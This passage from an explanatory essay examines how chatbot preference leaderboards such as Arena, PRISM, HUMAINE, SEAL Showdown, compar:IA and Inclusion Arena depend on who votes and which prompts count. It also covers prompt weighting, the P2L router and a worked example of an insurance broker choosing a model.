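The software board has the most familiar skew. According to Arena, its top four models in November 2026 were also the top four overall, and Gemini 4 Carbon led both boards. But GPT-6.1 Sol ranked 11th and GPT-6 Astra 15th for software, while no OpenAI model was in the overall top 15.

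Further down, some models had very different ranks. Both boards cover 427 models, so the ranks are directly comparable.

| Model | Rank overall | Rank for software and IT |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54 | 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 132 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 96 | 135 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 113 | 144 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 244 | 291 |
| Granite 4.2 3B | 305 | 261 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's fall of 37 places is unlikely to be noise. LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* already showed 54,137 votes for it in October 2025. If a third of those concerned software, the margin of error on its software score would be about five points. The change in score may still be modest, because a difference of a few points can move a model many places in the crowded middle of the board.

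The table also understates how much rankings differ between software and other uses. Software votes make up a third of the overall board, which makes the software and overall rankings more alike. Comparing software with everything else would show larger differences, as would the same comparison for any other category this large.

Creative writing, one of Arena's older categories, had a different leader. On the same day, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first in this category, four points ahead of the next model. It ranked eighth overall, 25 points behind Gemini 4 Carbon, and outside the top 15 for software. Its score relative to Gemini 4 Carbon was therefore at least 29 points higher in creative writing than overall.

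The Fable 5.2 example is less reliable than the Gemini 2.5 Pro one because Fable 5.2 was so new. It had probably just joined the board, since it wasn't among the first nine models on 18 November but its score four days later would have put it there. If it had 3,000 votes by 22 November, about 490 would have been on creative writing, with a margin of error of 31 points. Its first place in the category, and even its 29-point gain, could therefore be luck.

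Creative writing received 1,508,322 votes, 16% of the total. If the scores are right and Fable 5.2 leads Gemini 4 Carbon by four points there but trails by 25 overall, it must trail by about 31 points on all other prompts. Creative writing would then have to make up 88% of the mix for the two models to tie, or 69% if Fable 5.2 led the category by 15 points. Someone who mainly writes fiction might reasonably prefer Fable 5.2, but no realistic mix of general users would put it ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon on these figures.

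Like the Expert leaderboard, the occupational boards sort prompts, not the people who write them. This matters because *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that people's professions influence which models they prefer, as well as the topics they ask about.

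## Leaderboards built on other groups of users

Age, country and education, like profession, might influence which model a person prefers, but Arena's public data can't show whether they do. Other projects have therefore collected votes from paid study participants, users of a data company's chat app, the French public, and people who chat with fictional characters. These groups also ask for different things, so it's hard to tell whether a change in the ranking comes from the people or from their prompts.

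### PRISM

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) was the first carefully designed study of this kind. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people in late 2023 through Prolific, which supplies paid participants for online studies. Two groups of about 300 people each, one from the UK and one from the US, roughly matched their country's census by age, ethnicity and gender. The rest came from 33 national studies, sized so that no region would dominate. Only 28% of participants called themselves very familiar with language models.

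Participants described themselves in a survey and then held six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about their values, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message. Participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and Kirk and colleagues converted the ratings into wins and losses.

PRISM asked participants for conversations about values and controversy because it expected people to disagree most there. As a result, two thirds of the conversations behind the ranking were on subjects such as abortion, religion or the Israel–Palestine conflict. When participants could talk about anything, they more often chose recipes, travel and popular culture. PRISM has a more representative sample of people than Arena, at least for two countries, but its prompts are probably further from everyday use.

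Kirk and colleagues also applied their scoring method to public Arena votes, so the method can't explain differences between the two rankings. GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than on Arena, and open models such as the small Zephyr 7B did significantly better. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the topics, the participants or the incentives of a paid task could be responsible. They also told models to answer in 50 words or fewer, which may have contributed by removing any advantage from thoroughness. Refusals lowered ratings too, and models have more reason to refuse questions about abortion than questions about Python. But together, the answer features they measured explained only 6% of the variation in ratings.

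No model came close to pleasing everyone. Among US participants, the most popular model had a 45% chance of getting the top rating when it appeared with three others, compared with 25% for a model no better than the rest.

### HUMAINE

Prolific later ran a much larger study, HUMAINE, reported in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026). It collected 119,890 judgments of 28 models from 23,404 people in the UK and the US. Participants chose a subject, sent the same messages to two models for at least three rounds, and then picked the better one overall and on four narrower qualities. Each comparison produced five judgments, so the total is about 24,000 comparisons, or roughly one per person.

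The study recruited by age, ethnicity and political affiliation. Its statistical model, an extension of Bradley–Terry, gives each chatbot a basic strength plus an adjustment for every group, and then weights the groups by their share of the census:

strength in the population = basic strength + (age adjustment + ethnicity adjustment + politics adjustment) / √3

Each adjustment in the formula is the census-weighted average across the groups, and dividing by √3 keeps the three combined adjustments on the same scale as a single one. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. DeepSeek V3 was second, followed by Magistral Medium, Grok 4 and Grok 3, whose scores were close together.

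The census weights correct for who took part but not for what they talked about, so the sample can represent the public well and still misrepresent what the public asks chatbots. Information seeking made up 71.5% of conversations, compared with 40.5% of English conversations on Arena and 21.3% of ChatGPT messages. Personal advice made up 10.5% and technical assistance 2.4%. Writing, which accounts for 28% of ChatGPT messages, wasn't among the five most common types of task, and all types outside those five made up less than 11% combined. People paid for a 15-minute chat have to find something to talk about, and they may not have an email or other text to write.

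The choice of topics also limited what participants could judge. On trust, ethics and safety, 65% of comparisons were ties, compared with 10% for the overall choice. Petrova and colleagues suggest that ordinary conversation seldom brings out these qualities, so studying them would require specially designed prompts.

### SEAL Showdown

Scale AI's leaderboard, SEAL Showdown, collects votes from people during their own chats. Users of Scale's chat app register, choose a model and can switch at any time. The app occasionally offers to compare the current model with a rival, and users can decline before they see either answer. Arena's converted direct chats, introduced in 2026, work similarly, except that the site picks both models.

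Because users register, Scale can divide them by background. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), 32% live in Asia, 25% in North America and 20% in Europe. Their median age is 31, and 89% have a college degree. Showdown's population differs from Arena's but is not necessarily more representative, since its users are much better educated than the public. About 60% took part in three comparisons or fewer, and people with fewer than 20 comparisons supplied 95% of the votes. The published margins of error suggest a total of very roughly 75,000 votes, if the formula for Arena's margins applies here.

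Most Showdown prompts are questions, small talk or requests to write something. Coding makes up 12.4%, close to the 13.1% that Caoui found among Arena's English conversations in 2025. The two boards still rank some models differently. On 20 September 2025, GPT-5 Chat led Showdown with 1,113 points, ahead of Claude Opus 4.1 with 1,094. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were tied within the margin of error, at 1,066 and 1,060. On Arena's board of November 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro is 58 places above Claude Opus 4. These rankings are 14 months apart, so changes in Arena's voters could explain some of the difference.

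Scale's adjustments for style probably account for some of it too. Gemini 2.5 Pro was first on Showdown before any adjustment, and correcting for answer length alone moved it to fourth. Scale also corrects for loading time, which isn't among the features in Arena's original style control. Users tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load, perhaps because they saw the wait as a sign of careful thought. The correction therefore lowers slow models' scores, and on its own it moved the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second to seventh.

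Scale has a commercial interest in how people view such rankings because it sells training data and evaluations to model developers. It has promised not to share the leaderboard's votes with outsiders, and to withhold data from a very similar source for 60 days. After that, a developer could presumably buy conversations much like the ones that determine its models' ranks. Singh and colleagues raised the same concern about unequal access to Arena's data.

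### compar:IA

The French government's arena, compar:IA, is closer to Arena in design. Visitors need no account and receive no payment. Between its opening in October 2024 and February 2026, the site had more than 300,000 visitors, who entered over 600,000 prompts and cast more than 250,000 votes (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026, *compar:IA*). About 89% of the prompts were in French.

Science and technology account for 17.7% of compar:IA's topic labels, education for 14.3% and business for 10.1%. Termignon and colleagues think the large share of educational prompts comes from use in schools. That share could grow, because a national platform for digital skills has added compar:IA to its AI course and expects more than 1.5 million students to use it in 2026, about five times the number of all earlier visitors. Professional requests are probably rare, since the site warns users that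 it may publish what they type. It collects no data on their age, job or education, so nobody can weight the votes to match the French population.

The first compar:IA ranking, in November 2025, put the French model Mistral Medium 3.1 first, followed by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash. aivancity, a French school of AI, called the ranking a "barometer of perception", objecting that the votes reward fluent writing more than accuracy and favour consumer models over specialised ones. Termignon and colleagues largely agree, and describe the ranking as exploratory and educational.

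National loyalty probably doesn't explain Mistral's success, because the site hides the models' names until after the vote. It is still possible, because visitors can choose which two models to compare, and 19% of decisive votes come from such pairs.

Formatting is a better explanation. In *What Wins a Vote?*, a preprint dated 30 September 2026, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent analysed 137,113 decisive French votes on 116 models. They reconstructed the text each voter saw and applied a form of style control. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning. This fell to 11% when they also accounted for length and language, partly because long answers tend to contain more bold text. Varied vocabulary raised the odds by about 17%. Adjusting for formatting moved Mistral Medium 3.1 from second place to 15th and Mistral Large from third to 24th.

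The live site now adjusts for length and formatting by default. Its rankings on 27 July 2026 show how much depends on that setting:

| Model | Rank without adjustment | Rank with adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 47 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 27 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 2 | 28 |

Better answers may have a clearer structure, so the order adjusted for formatting is not necessarily the true one. Zilinskas and colleagues compared both versions of their ranking with seven tests of ability that don't rely on votes. The adjusted version agreed slightly less well with all seven, though each difference was within the margin of error.

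The effect of formatting also seems to depend on the prompt's topic. One standard deviation more bold text raised the odds of winning by 64% on prompts about politics and by 15% on prompts about education. Some of these estimates have wide margins of error, but they suggest that an influx of students could change the ranking because people judge answers to schoolwork differently, even if no model got better or worse at schoolwork.

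#### Agreement with Arena

Zilinskas and colleagues also compared compar:IA's ranking with Arena's rankings of 16 July 2026, the best same-date comparison for any of these projects. The table shows Spearman correlations.

| Arena ranking | Models in common | Neither adjusted for style | Both adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 49 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| French prompts | 40 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

A correlation of 0.8 usually means that the two rankings put about a fifth of model pairs in opposite order. Arena's French ranking agrees with compar:IA no better than its overall ranking does. It should agree better if the sites differed mainly because people judge French answers differently from English ones, so the result suggests that the difference comes mostly from something other than language. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Arena has fewer French votes, which makes its French ranking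 noisier, and the comparison covers fewer models.

### Votes inside consumer apps

*Inclusion Arena* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) takes its votes from apps that people already use for other purposes. It had collected 501,003 comparisons from 46,611 users by July 2025. The system interrupts a conversation at random, shows two or three replies from different models and asks the user to choose one. It mostly pairs models with similar scores, because a comparison between a strong and a weak model reveals little.

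The two apps are Joyland, where people chat with fictional characters, and T-Box, which offers practical tools. One app supplied over 98% of the comparisons. It is probably Joyland, because its conversations average about nine rounds, compared with two in the other app. The overall ranking therefore reflects character chat almost entirely. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that models may rank differently in the two apps, and they plan a separate leaderboard for each.

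They also found that a single ranking of the models fitted their votes better than it fitted Arena's, which showed more signs of cycles (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A). They see this as a benefit of using prompts from real apps. But cycles can arise when different models are best at different tasks, so a simpler explanation is that nearly all their users want the same kind of thing.

Wang and colleagues discard as invalid any comparison in which a model refuses to reply. This filter probably matters a great deal for role play, because a chatbot that often breaks off a scene would annoy Joyland's users without lowering its place on the leaderboard. In PRISM, by contrast, refusals counted against a model.

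### Separating the people from the prompts

These projects differ from Arena, and from one another, in almost everything that could affect a ranking.

| Project | Who votes | What they mostly ask | When they compare answers | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Paid participants from many countries | Questions about values and controversies | After the opening message | 21 |
| HUMAINE | Paid participants in the UK and US | Questions of fact | After three or more rounds | 28 |
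| SEAL Showdown | Registered users of Scale's app | Questions and small talk | During their own chats | 13 |
| compar:IA | French public, including many students | Questions about science, education and business | Usually after one message | 116 |
| Inclusion Arena | Users of two apps | Character chat | During their own chats | 49 |

HUMAINE put Gemini 2.5 Pro first and Showdown put GPT-5 Chat first, but that doesn't necessarily mean Prolific's participants and Scale's users have different tastes. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also first on Showdown before Scale adjusted for style, and HUMAINE made no such adjustment. The other four models in HUMAINE's top five, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, weren't on Showdown's list. The two groups may agree quite well on the little that can be compared.

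#### Age or subject?

Comparing groups within one project removes some of these differences, since everyone uses the same interface and models. HUMAINE found that a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. The larger differences for age are unlikely to be due to chance, because the study has fewer age groups than political or ethnic groups, so each age group contains more people and its rankings should be less noisy.

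However, participants chose their own subjects, and HUMAINE's formula has no term for the subject. Suppose a model wins 60% of comparisons on creative subjects and 45% on health, whatever the voter's age. If half of young people's conversations are creative and half are about health, the model wins 52.5% of their votes. If 90% of older people's conversations are about health and the rest are creative, it wins only 46.5% of theirs. The gap is about 42 points on Arena's scale, even though young and old people have the same taste in answers.

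In PRISM, older participants talked more about elections and travel than younger ones did, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region. PaLM 2 dropped four places among Americans, possibly because of the subjects they chose. Mistral 7B gained seven places in Africa and Llama 7B lost seven in Asia, but PRISM's regional samples are small, and Kirk and colleagues warn that rankings from 100 people are very noisy.

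HUMAINE's public data include labels for each conversation's subject, so anyone could compare age groups within health, sports or cooking. This would show whether Magistral Medium's decline with users' age persists when the subject is the same.

#### The same people with different prompts

PRISM comes closest to isolating the effect of prompts. For its main ranking, Kirk and colleagues used 1,246 people who each held the same number of conversations of every type, so the voters, interface and models stayed the same while the type of conversation changed. Zephyr 7B ranked high on controversial subjects but not in free conversation, and Claude 2 did the opposite. Differences between groups of users can't explain this reversal.

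The average model answered about 420 opening messages of each type, so small shifts between types could be due to chance. PRISM also chose its conversation types to provoke disagreement, and a conversation about a recipe differs more from an argument about abortion than most leaderboards' prompts differ from each other.

Showdown offers similar but weaker evidence. Scale compared Claude models with and without thinking, and found that thinking helped on difficult prompts but made little difference on easy ones. Showdown's users seldom asked difficult questions, so thinking had little effect on their overall preference. Unlike PRISM's comparison, this one doesn't hold the voters fixed, because the people who ask difficult questions may differ from the rest.

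#### The same prompts with different people

The reverse test would show people from different groups the same prompts and answers. None of these five projects did that on a large scale. PRISM offers a small substitute, because some participants happened to ask almost the same question. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious people asked whether God exists. People in such clusters still preferred different answers, so disagreement doesn't come only from asking different questions. But groups of 14 people are too small to show whether religion, age or country explains the disagreement, or how much it would change a leaderboard.

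One experiment could measure the effects of both prompts and voters. Researchers would take prompts from Arena and from another group, such as HUMAINE's participants, have the same two models answer all of them, and ask people from both groups to vote on both sets. The prompts would be responsible if the models' order changed with the prompt set regardless of who voted, and the voters' tastes would be responsible if it changed with the voters regardless of which prompts they saw. Detecting a difference of 20 points for one pair of models would take about 2,300 independent votes for each of the four combinations of prompts and voters, or 9,300 in total, which is fewer than Arena collected each day in late November 2026.

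Votes on other people's prompts in this experiment would show how tastes differ between groups, but would unavoidably miss part of what makes an answer useful to the person who asked. For example, someone who asks how to reply to a landlord knows the landlord, the flat and what they hope to achieve, while a stranger judging the same two answers can only guess at these.

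## Ways to choose which prompts count

People who disagree about the right mix of prompts often want rankings for different purposes. *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026), a paper on the related problem of tracking brands in AI-generated answers, distinguishes three. A controlled benchmark compares systems on fixed cases, a strategic panel gives more weight to situations its designers consider important, and a usage estimate reflects what a stated population asks. The paper argues that the first two are legitimate and mislead only when they are presented as usage estimates. Each of the five approaches below suits some purpose and has a drawback.

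### Count whatever visitors type

Arena's main ranking counts votes on whatever visitors ask, so nobody has to predict what people will want. New uses for chatbots enter the ranking within days, while a fixed list from 2024 doesn't include them. Developers also can't train on questions that nobody has asked yet.

The drawback of this approach is that the ranking depends on who votes and how often. Arena's staff also still choose which votes to filter out and which to add, without a stated target.

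In August 2026, Arena wrote that a single ranking based only on performance was "no longer sufficient" for agents, which carry out whole tasks. It added separate agent rankings for code, chat and work, along with each model's cost per task.

### Count hard prompts

If all the leading models handle easy requests equally well, those requests add only noise, and dropping them doesn't change the ranking. According to a calculation by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, if hard prompts widen a 51-to-49 advantage to 55-to-45, the ranking needs only about one twenty-fourth as many informative comparisons. For this reason, Arena recommends its Expert board for telling frontier models apart. The board suits a developer who wants to know whether a new model is an advance, or a laboratory whose own questions are difficult.

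The argument for counting only hard prompts fails when models also differ on easy ones. Grok 4.1 narrowly led Claude Opus 4.5 on general prompts but trailed far behind it on expert prompts, so counting only the expert prompts reversed their order. A ranking based on hard prompts is more precise, but it could lead someone with ordinary requests to choose the wrong model.

### Mirror a named population

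Naming the population that a leaderboard is meant to represent lets others check whether it does. For example, if that population is ChatGPT's consumer users, anyone can compare the leaderboard's mix of prompts with OpenAI's published shares.

*Trace2Eval* (2026) shows how to pick a small set in which common tasks stay common, unlike in Arena-Hard. Its researchers had 14,603 records of coding work, labelled by features such as task type, technical domain and the user's role, and first chose 300 candidates. They set a quota for each label by multiplying its share of the records by 300 and rounding down, then gave the remaining places to the labels with the largest fractions left over. For example, a label on 12.4% of the records would get 37 places. Each record has several labels, so adding one to fill one label's quota can push another label over its own. The algorithm therefore adds records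 step by step to reduce the remaining gaps.

Choosing which users the prompts should represent is harder than matching the prompts to those users. ChatGPT's consumer users are a defensible target, but so is everyone who uses chatbots or coding agents, and different models can do best on the two groups' requests.

People also change their prompts to suit the model they have. In an example from *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026), two models each succeed on 90% of routine writing tasks, but on difficult tasks the stronger succeeds 70% of the time and the weaker 30%. The stronger model wins on any shared set of prompts that includes difficult ones. But users who find that it copes with difficult tasks bring it more of them. By the second turn these make up eight ninths of its prompts, and its success rate is

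(1/9) × 90% + (8/9) × 70% = 72%

The weaker model's success rate is higher than that if fewer than about 30% of its own prompts are difficult, which is likely if its users have stopped giving it difficult tasks. For the same reason, a log of past use probably understates demand for tasks that older models did badly.

A ranking based on a perfectly representative sample can still serve large minorities badly. Haghtalab and colleagues propose keeping a single ranking but requiring it to be locally stable. This means that, for every *k*, no model outside the top *k* is preferred to all of the top *k* models by more than 1/*k* of users. In their example with a divided population and six models, 40% of users prefer *f* to all of the top three. This exceeds the limit of one third, so the ranking is not locally stable. Moving *f* into the top three would give those users a model they like.

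Their algorithm for choosing a top *k* guarantees only a looser limit of about 16/*k*. This is above 100% for any *k* below 16, so the guarantee is meaningless for the places most readers look at. In experiments based on Arena data, the algorithm did much better than its guarantee. However, it needs many comparisons from each user, roughly in proportion to *k*, and Arena's early voters averaged fewer than three.

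### Let each reader set the weights

A leaderboard could let readers choose which prompts count instead of choosing one population for everyone. *Who Defines "Best"?* introduces a prototype that does this with Arena's 2025 release.

The left side of the screen shows the prompts' topics as a tree. A reader adds the relevant topics, removes unsuitable subtopics and gives the important ones more weight. Clicking a magnifying glass shows real prompts from a topic, which helps because a label like "education" could cover anything from spelling to quantum mechanics. The right side ranks the models for the chosen mix and colours each model's win rate in each topic, so unusual strengths stand out. The ranking updates whenever the reader changes the selection.

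Ten people tried the prototype in 45-minute video sessions. All had experience developing or evaluating AI models, and they included AI engineers, a security consultant, a credit analyst and a university lecturer. After a short tutorial, each had to pick the best of ten models for a task while thinking aloud. The task came from their own work or was supplied by the researchers, such as a customer-service chatbot for an online shop.

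Several participants found that a broad topic contained material they didn't need. One, choosing a model for teaching maths, kept the school and early university topics and dropped the advanced ones. Another had considered Claude Opus the best model but found Gemini Pro ahead on the chosen topics. One participant dismissed Kimi's 100% win rate in a topic because it came from few votes, and another added related topics to get more data. Two doubled a topic's weight using the option provided, and a third said they had mentally discounted a topic that students could handle without help.

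A study this small can show what people might do with such a tool and which features they find useful, but not how common any behaviour is. If two out of ten people double a weight, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all such users who would do so runs from about 3% to 56%. The study also had no comparison group using an ordinary leaderboard, and nobody checked whether the chosen models worked better afterwards. Managers with no experience of evaluating models might well have trusted the 100% figure for Kimi.

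The prototype ranks models by plain win rate, which ignores opponents' strength. It also can't rank models that Arena's visitors never judged. The paper's example of using the prototype is a fictional team choosing among ten in-house models, but the team would first have to collect votes on those models.

Users who set their own weights can choose them badly. *Who Defines "Best"?* warns that the weights may reflect narrow aims or an organisation's biases. A company could search for weights that rank its own model first and publish only that ranking. Many readers will probably never change the settings, so somebody still has to choose a default.

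*What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) gives a way to calculate the smallest change in prompt weights that would erase a model's lead. Suppose model A wins 54% of its battles against model B on summaries and 47% on letters, and a reader weights the two tasks equally. A's overall win rate is then 50.5%. Each percentage point of weight moved from summaries to letters lowers that rate by 0.07 points, so moving about seven points makes the models equal. A reader who isn't sure of the weights to within seven points shouldn't rely on A's lead.

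Too little data is often a bigger obstacle than the choice of weights. Huang examined the top ten systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, and checked whether each pair's order would hold if every software project counted equally. Of the 45 pairs, five had a clear and stable order, one had an order that depended on the weights, and 39 were too close to rank.

### Predict a ranking for each prompt

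Dividing the votes into more groups leaves fewer in each. Prompt-to-Leaderboard (P2L), which Frick and colleagues introduced in 2025, is meant to overcome this problem by learning from votes on related prompts.

P2L starts with a small chat model with 135 million to 7 billion parameters. Frick and colleagues replaced its final layer, which predicts the next word, with a "coefficient head" that has one output for each model on the leaderboard. The network takes only a prompt as input and produces 130 Bradley–Terry strengths, which together form a leaderboard for that prompt. It can therefore rank the models before any of them has replied.

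The training data are up to 1.5 million Arena votes. For each vote, the network uses the prompt to produce a strength for each of the two models, and the difference between the strengths gives a predicted probability for each outcome. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the voter's choice. If A's predicted chance of winning is 70%, the penalty is 0.36 when A wins and 1.20 when B wins. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average penalty. A network that produced the same strengths for every prompt would reproduce the ordinary leaderboard.

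Another version also uses ties and votes for "both are bad". It adds an imaginary bad model with strength zero, so that

P(both are bad) = 1 / (1 + e^*a* + e^*b*)

where *a* and *b* are the two models' strengths on that prompt. If both strengths are 0, a third of voters should reject both answers, and if both are 2, about 6% should. The strengths therefore indicate whether a model is good enough as well as whether it beats its rivals.

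#### From single prompts to a chosen set

To rank models for a company, P2L predicts each model's strength on every prompt in the company's log, converts the strengths into win probabilities and averages those across prompts. It then fits a single set of ordinary Bradley–Terry scores to the averages. Suppose model A leads model B by 1 unit of strength on one prompt and trails by 0.5 on another. A's chances of winning are 73% and 38%, which average 55%, and the fitted lead is about 38 points on Arena's scale.

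Frick and colleagues tested this on two large categories, Chinese prompts and maths. They compared P2L's combined ranking with one calculated from held-out votes in the same category. With 100 to 250 prompts, P2L came about as close to the held-out ranking as an ordinary leaderboard fitted to the category's training votes. An ordinary ranking needs thousands of votes. P2L needs far fewer prompts, but its network had already learned from many votes on Chinese and maths prompts. For a subject that Arena's visitors rarely raise, 250 prompts would represent the company's needs well but would not be enough to identify which model meets them.

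#### How well the predictions work

On 41,507 held-out comparisons, P2L predicted votes much better than the overall leaderboard did. The best version improved on the leaderboard by several times as much as the leaderboard improved on guessing. Predictions got better with larger networks and with more training votes.

P2L can also act as a router, a system that sends each prompt to the model predicted to do best. In January 2025 Frick and colleagues entered four routers on Arena as ordinary models, each with 34 models to choose from, and collected 8,616 votes. The routers tended to send maths to OpenAI's o1 and creative writing to Gemini-exp-1206, the strongest single model of the 34. All four beat Gemini-exp-1206. The best scored 1,389 points against its 1,364, a gap that corresponds to winning about 54% of battles between the two. With roughly 2,000 votes per router, each score has a margin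 of error of around 15 points, so the scores don't reliably rank the four routers. The gain over a single model is more convincing because all four routers achieved it.

Like the training data, these tests used Arena's prompts and voters. P2L's only input is the prompt, so it predicts what Arena's voters would prefer, even if the person asking has quite different tastes. P2L also has no output for a newly released model until people have voted on that model and someone has retrained P2L.

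#### Prompts unlike those in training

P2L produces a complete ranking for any text, but without a margin of error that would show when a prompt is unfamiliar. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* shows why this matters by comparing five chatbots with a simpler model that predicts their strength from a prompt's length. When the length was far beyond the observed range, every chatbot's interval widened to cover all five ranks.

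Frick and colleagues tested P2L on LiveBench, a set of 1,000 questions with checkable answers in subjects such as maths, coding and reasoning. The largest router scored 59.3, practically tied with the best single model, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 59.2. They also write that even much smaller versions "match or exceed" the top single models, but in their results the next best router scored 58.4, behind two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Still, using P2L worked far better than choosing ChatGPT-4o for its Arena rank would have. ChatGPT-4o was one of the top models on Arena at the time but scored only 49.4 on LiveBench.

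Research on other routers suggests similar caution:

- In *LLM Router* (2026), routers trained only on science and technology questions lost between 0.4 and 5.7 percentage points of accuracy on humanities and social science questions, compared with routers trained on a full mix.
- *SeLMRoute* (2026) found that leaving a whole subject area out of training made routing harder than leaving out a single dataset.
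- In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026), no router beat the best single model on unfamiliar prompts when cost didn't matter.

*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten routing methods, not including P2L, across 21 datasets. Several, including the commercial router OpenRouter, did not reliably beat the best single model. The leading methods had similar scores, about as good as using the best model for each dataset. Li, Zhang and colleagues infer that much of the benefit of routing comes from broad distinctions, such as maths versus code. If that holds for chat, a reader who weights a few well-chosen topics would get most of the benefit of per-prompt predictions.

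#### Max

Arena launched a router called Max in February 2026 and said it drew on more than five million votes. A test version ranked first on the text board with 1,500 points. A faster version scored 1,495 and started its answers over 16 seconds sooner than the next-best model. Arena hasn't said whether Max uses P2L. The test version's codename, theta-hat, is the symbol Frick and colleagues use for their trained network, but statisticians use it for estimates of all kinds.

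On fixed benchmarks, Max did about as well as the top models but didn't have the clear lead it had on Arena. The same was true of P2L. Max has since expanded to images and other media. It sent 62% of questions about pictures to one model, and Arena attributes a 12-point gain to sending the other 38% to other models. In October 2026 Arena released a version for agents that it says costs 37% less than top models. Max is convenient for people who want a good answer without studying a leaderboard, but its choices are still based on the preferences of Arena's visitors.

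### An example: ranking models for one firm

Suppose an insurance broker uses a chatbot mostly to summarise documents and write letters to customers. The firm's figures below are invented, and so are the shares of summaries and letters in Arena's data.

The firm starts by drawing 400 requests at random from the last three months. A language model labels each one, and an employee checks a quarter of the labels. Summaries make up 45% of the requests and letters 35%, each with a margin of error of about five percentage points. That is accurate enough, because an error of that size in the weights usually changes a model's overall win rate by less than a point.

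Next, the firm applies the same labels to Arena's 2025 release and works out the weights.

| Type of request | Share at the firm | Share of Arena votes | Weight per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 45% | 3% | 15 |
| Letters | 35% | 4% | 8.75 |
| Everything else | 20% | 93% | 0.22 |

Before trusting the result, the firm checks that every model has votes in each row, as Huang recommends, and calculates the effective sample size. For the 135,634 votes, it is about 13,800. An average model has roughly 5,100 votes and an effective sample size of about 520, which gives a margin of error of 30 points on its score and 42 on the gap between two models. Even with every vote counted fully, *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* could only place o3, second by score, between second and seventh. The firm can therefore rule out weak models but can't tell which model is best.

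The release also covers only models from mid-2025. For newer ones, the firm has to look at Arena's current boards for business and for writing. These categories are broader than the firm's and can overlap, so exact weights would be pointless. The firm picks three models that do well on both boards and meet its budget and privacy rules.

It then tests these three models on 250 new requests, with summaries and letters in the right proportions. The employees who made the requests compare the answers in pairs, without seeing the models' names. Comparing three pairs of models on 250 requests takes 750 comparisons, or about 38 hours of work at three minutes each. If 40% are ties, each pair of models has 150 decisive comparisons, roughly enough to detect a 60-to-40 advantage.

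The firm should decide in advance how large a difference would matter. Huang declares a winner only if the confidence interval excludes a tie and the lead exceeds a practical margin, by default two percentage points. The firm requires a more expensive model to win at least 55% of decisive comparisons. Model A beats B in 96 of 150, or 64%, with an interval from 56% to 72%, so the firm drops B. A beats C in 81 of 150, or 54%, with an interval from 46% to 62%. The firm prefers C because it is cheaper and A's win rate is below 55%.

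Preferences aren't enough to judge summaries, because a fluent summary can leave out the one exclusion that matters to a customer. An experienced broker checks 50 summaries from each of A and C against the original documents and counts the serious errors. If C's summaries have clearly more, the firm should pay for A.

The firm will need to label a new sample after some months, since employees may give a better model harder work. If it compares the models in daily use, it should send the same requests to both. If each team used a different model, the better one could look worse because its team would give it harder tasks.
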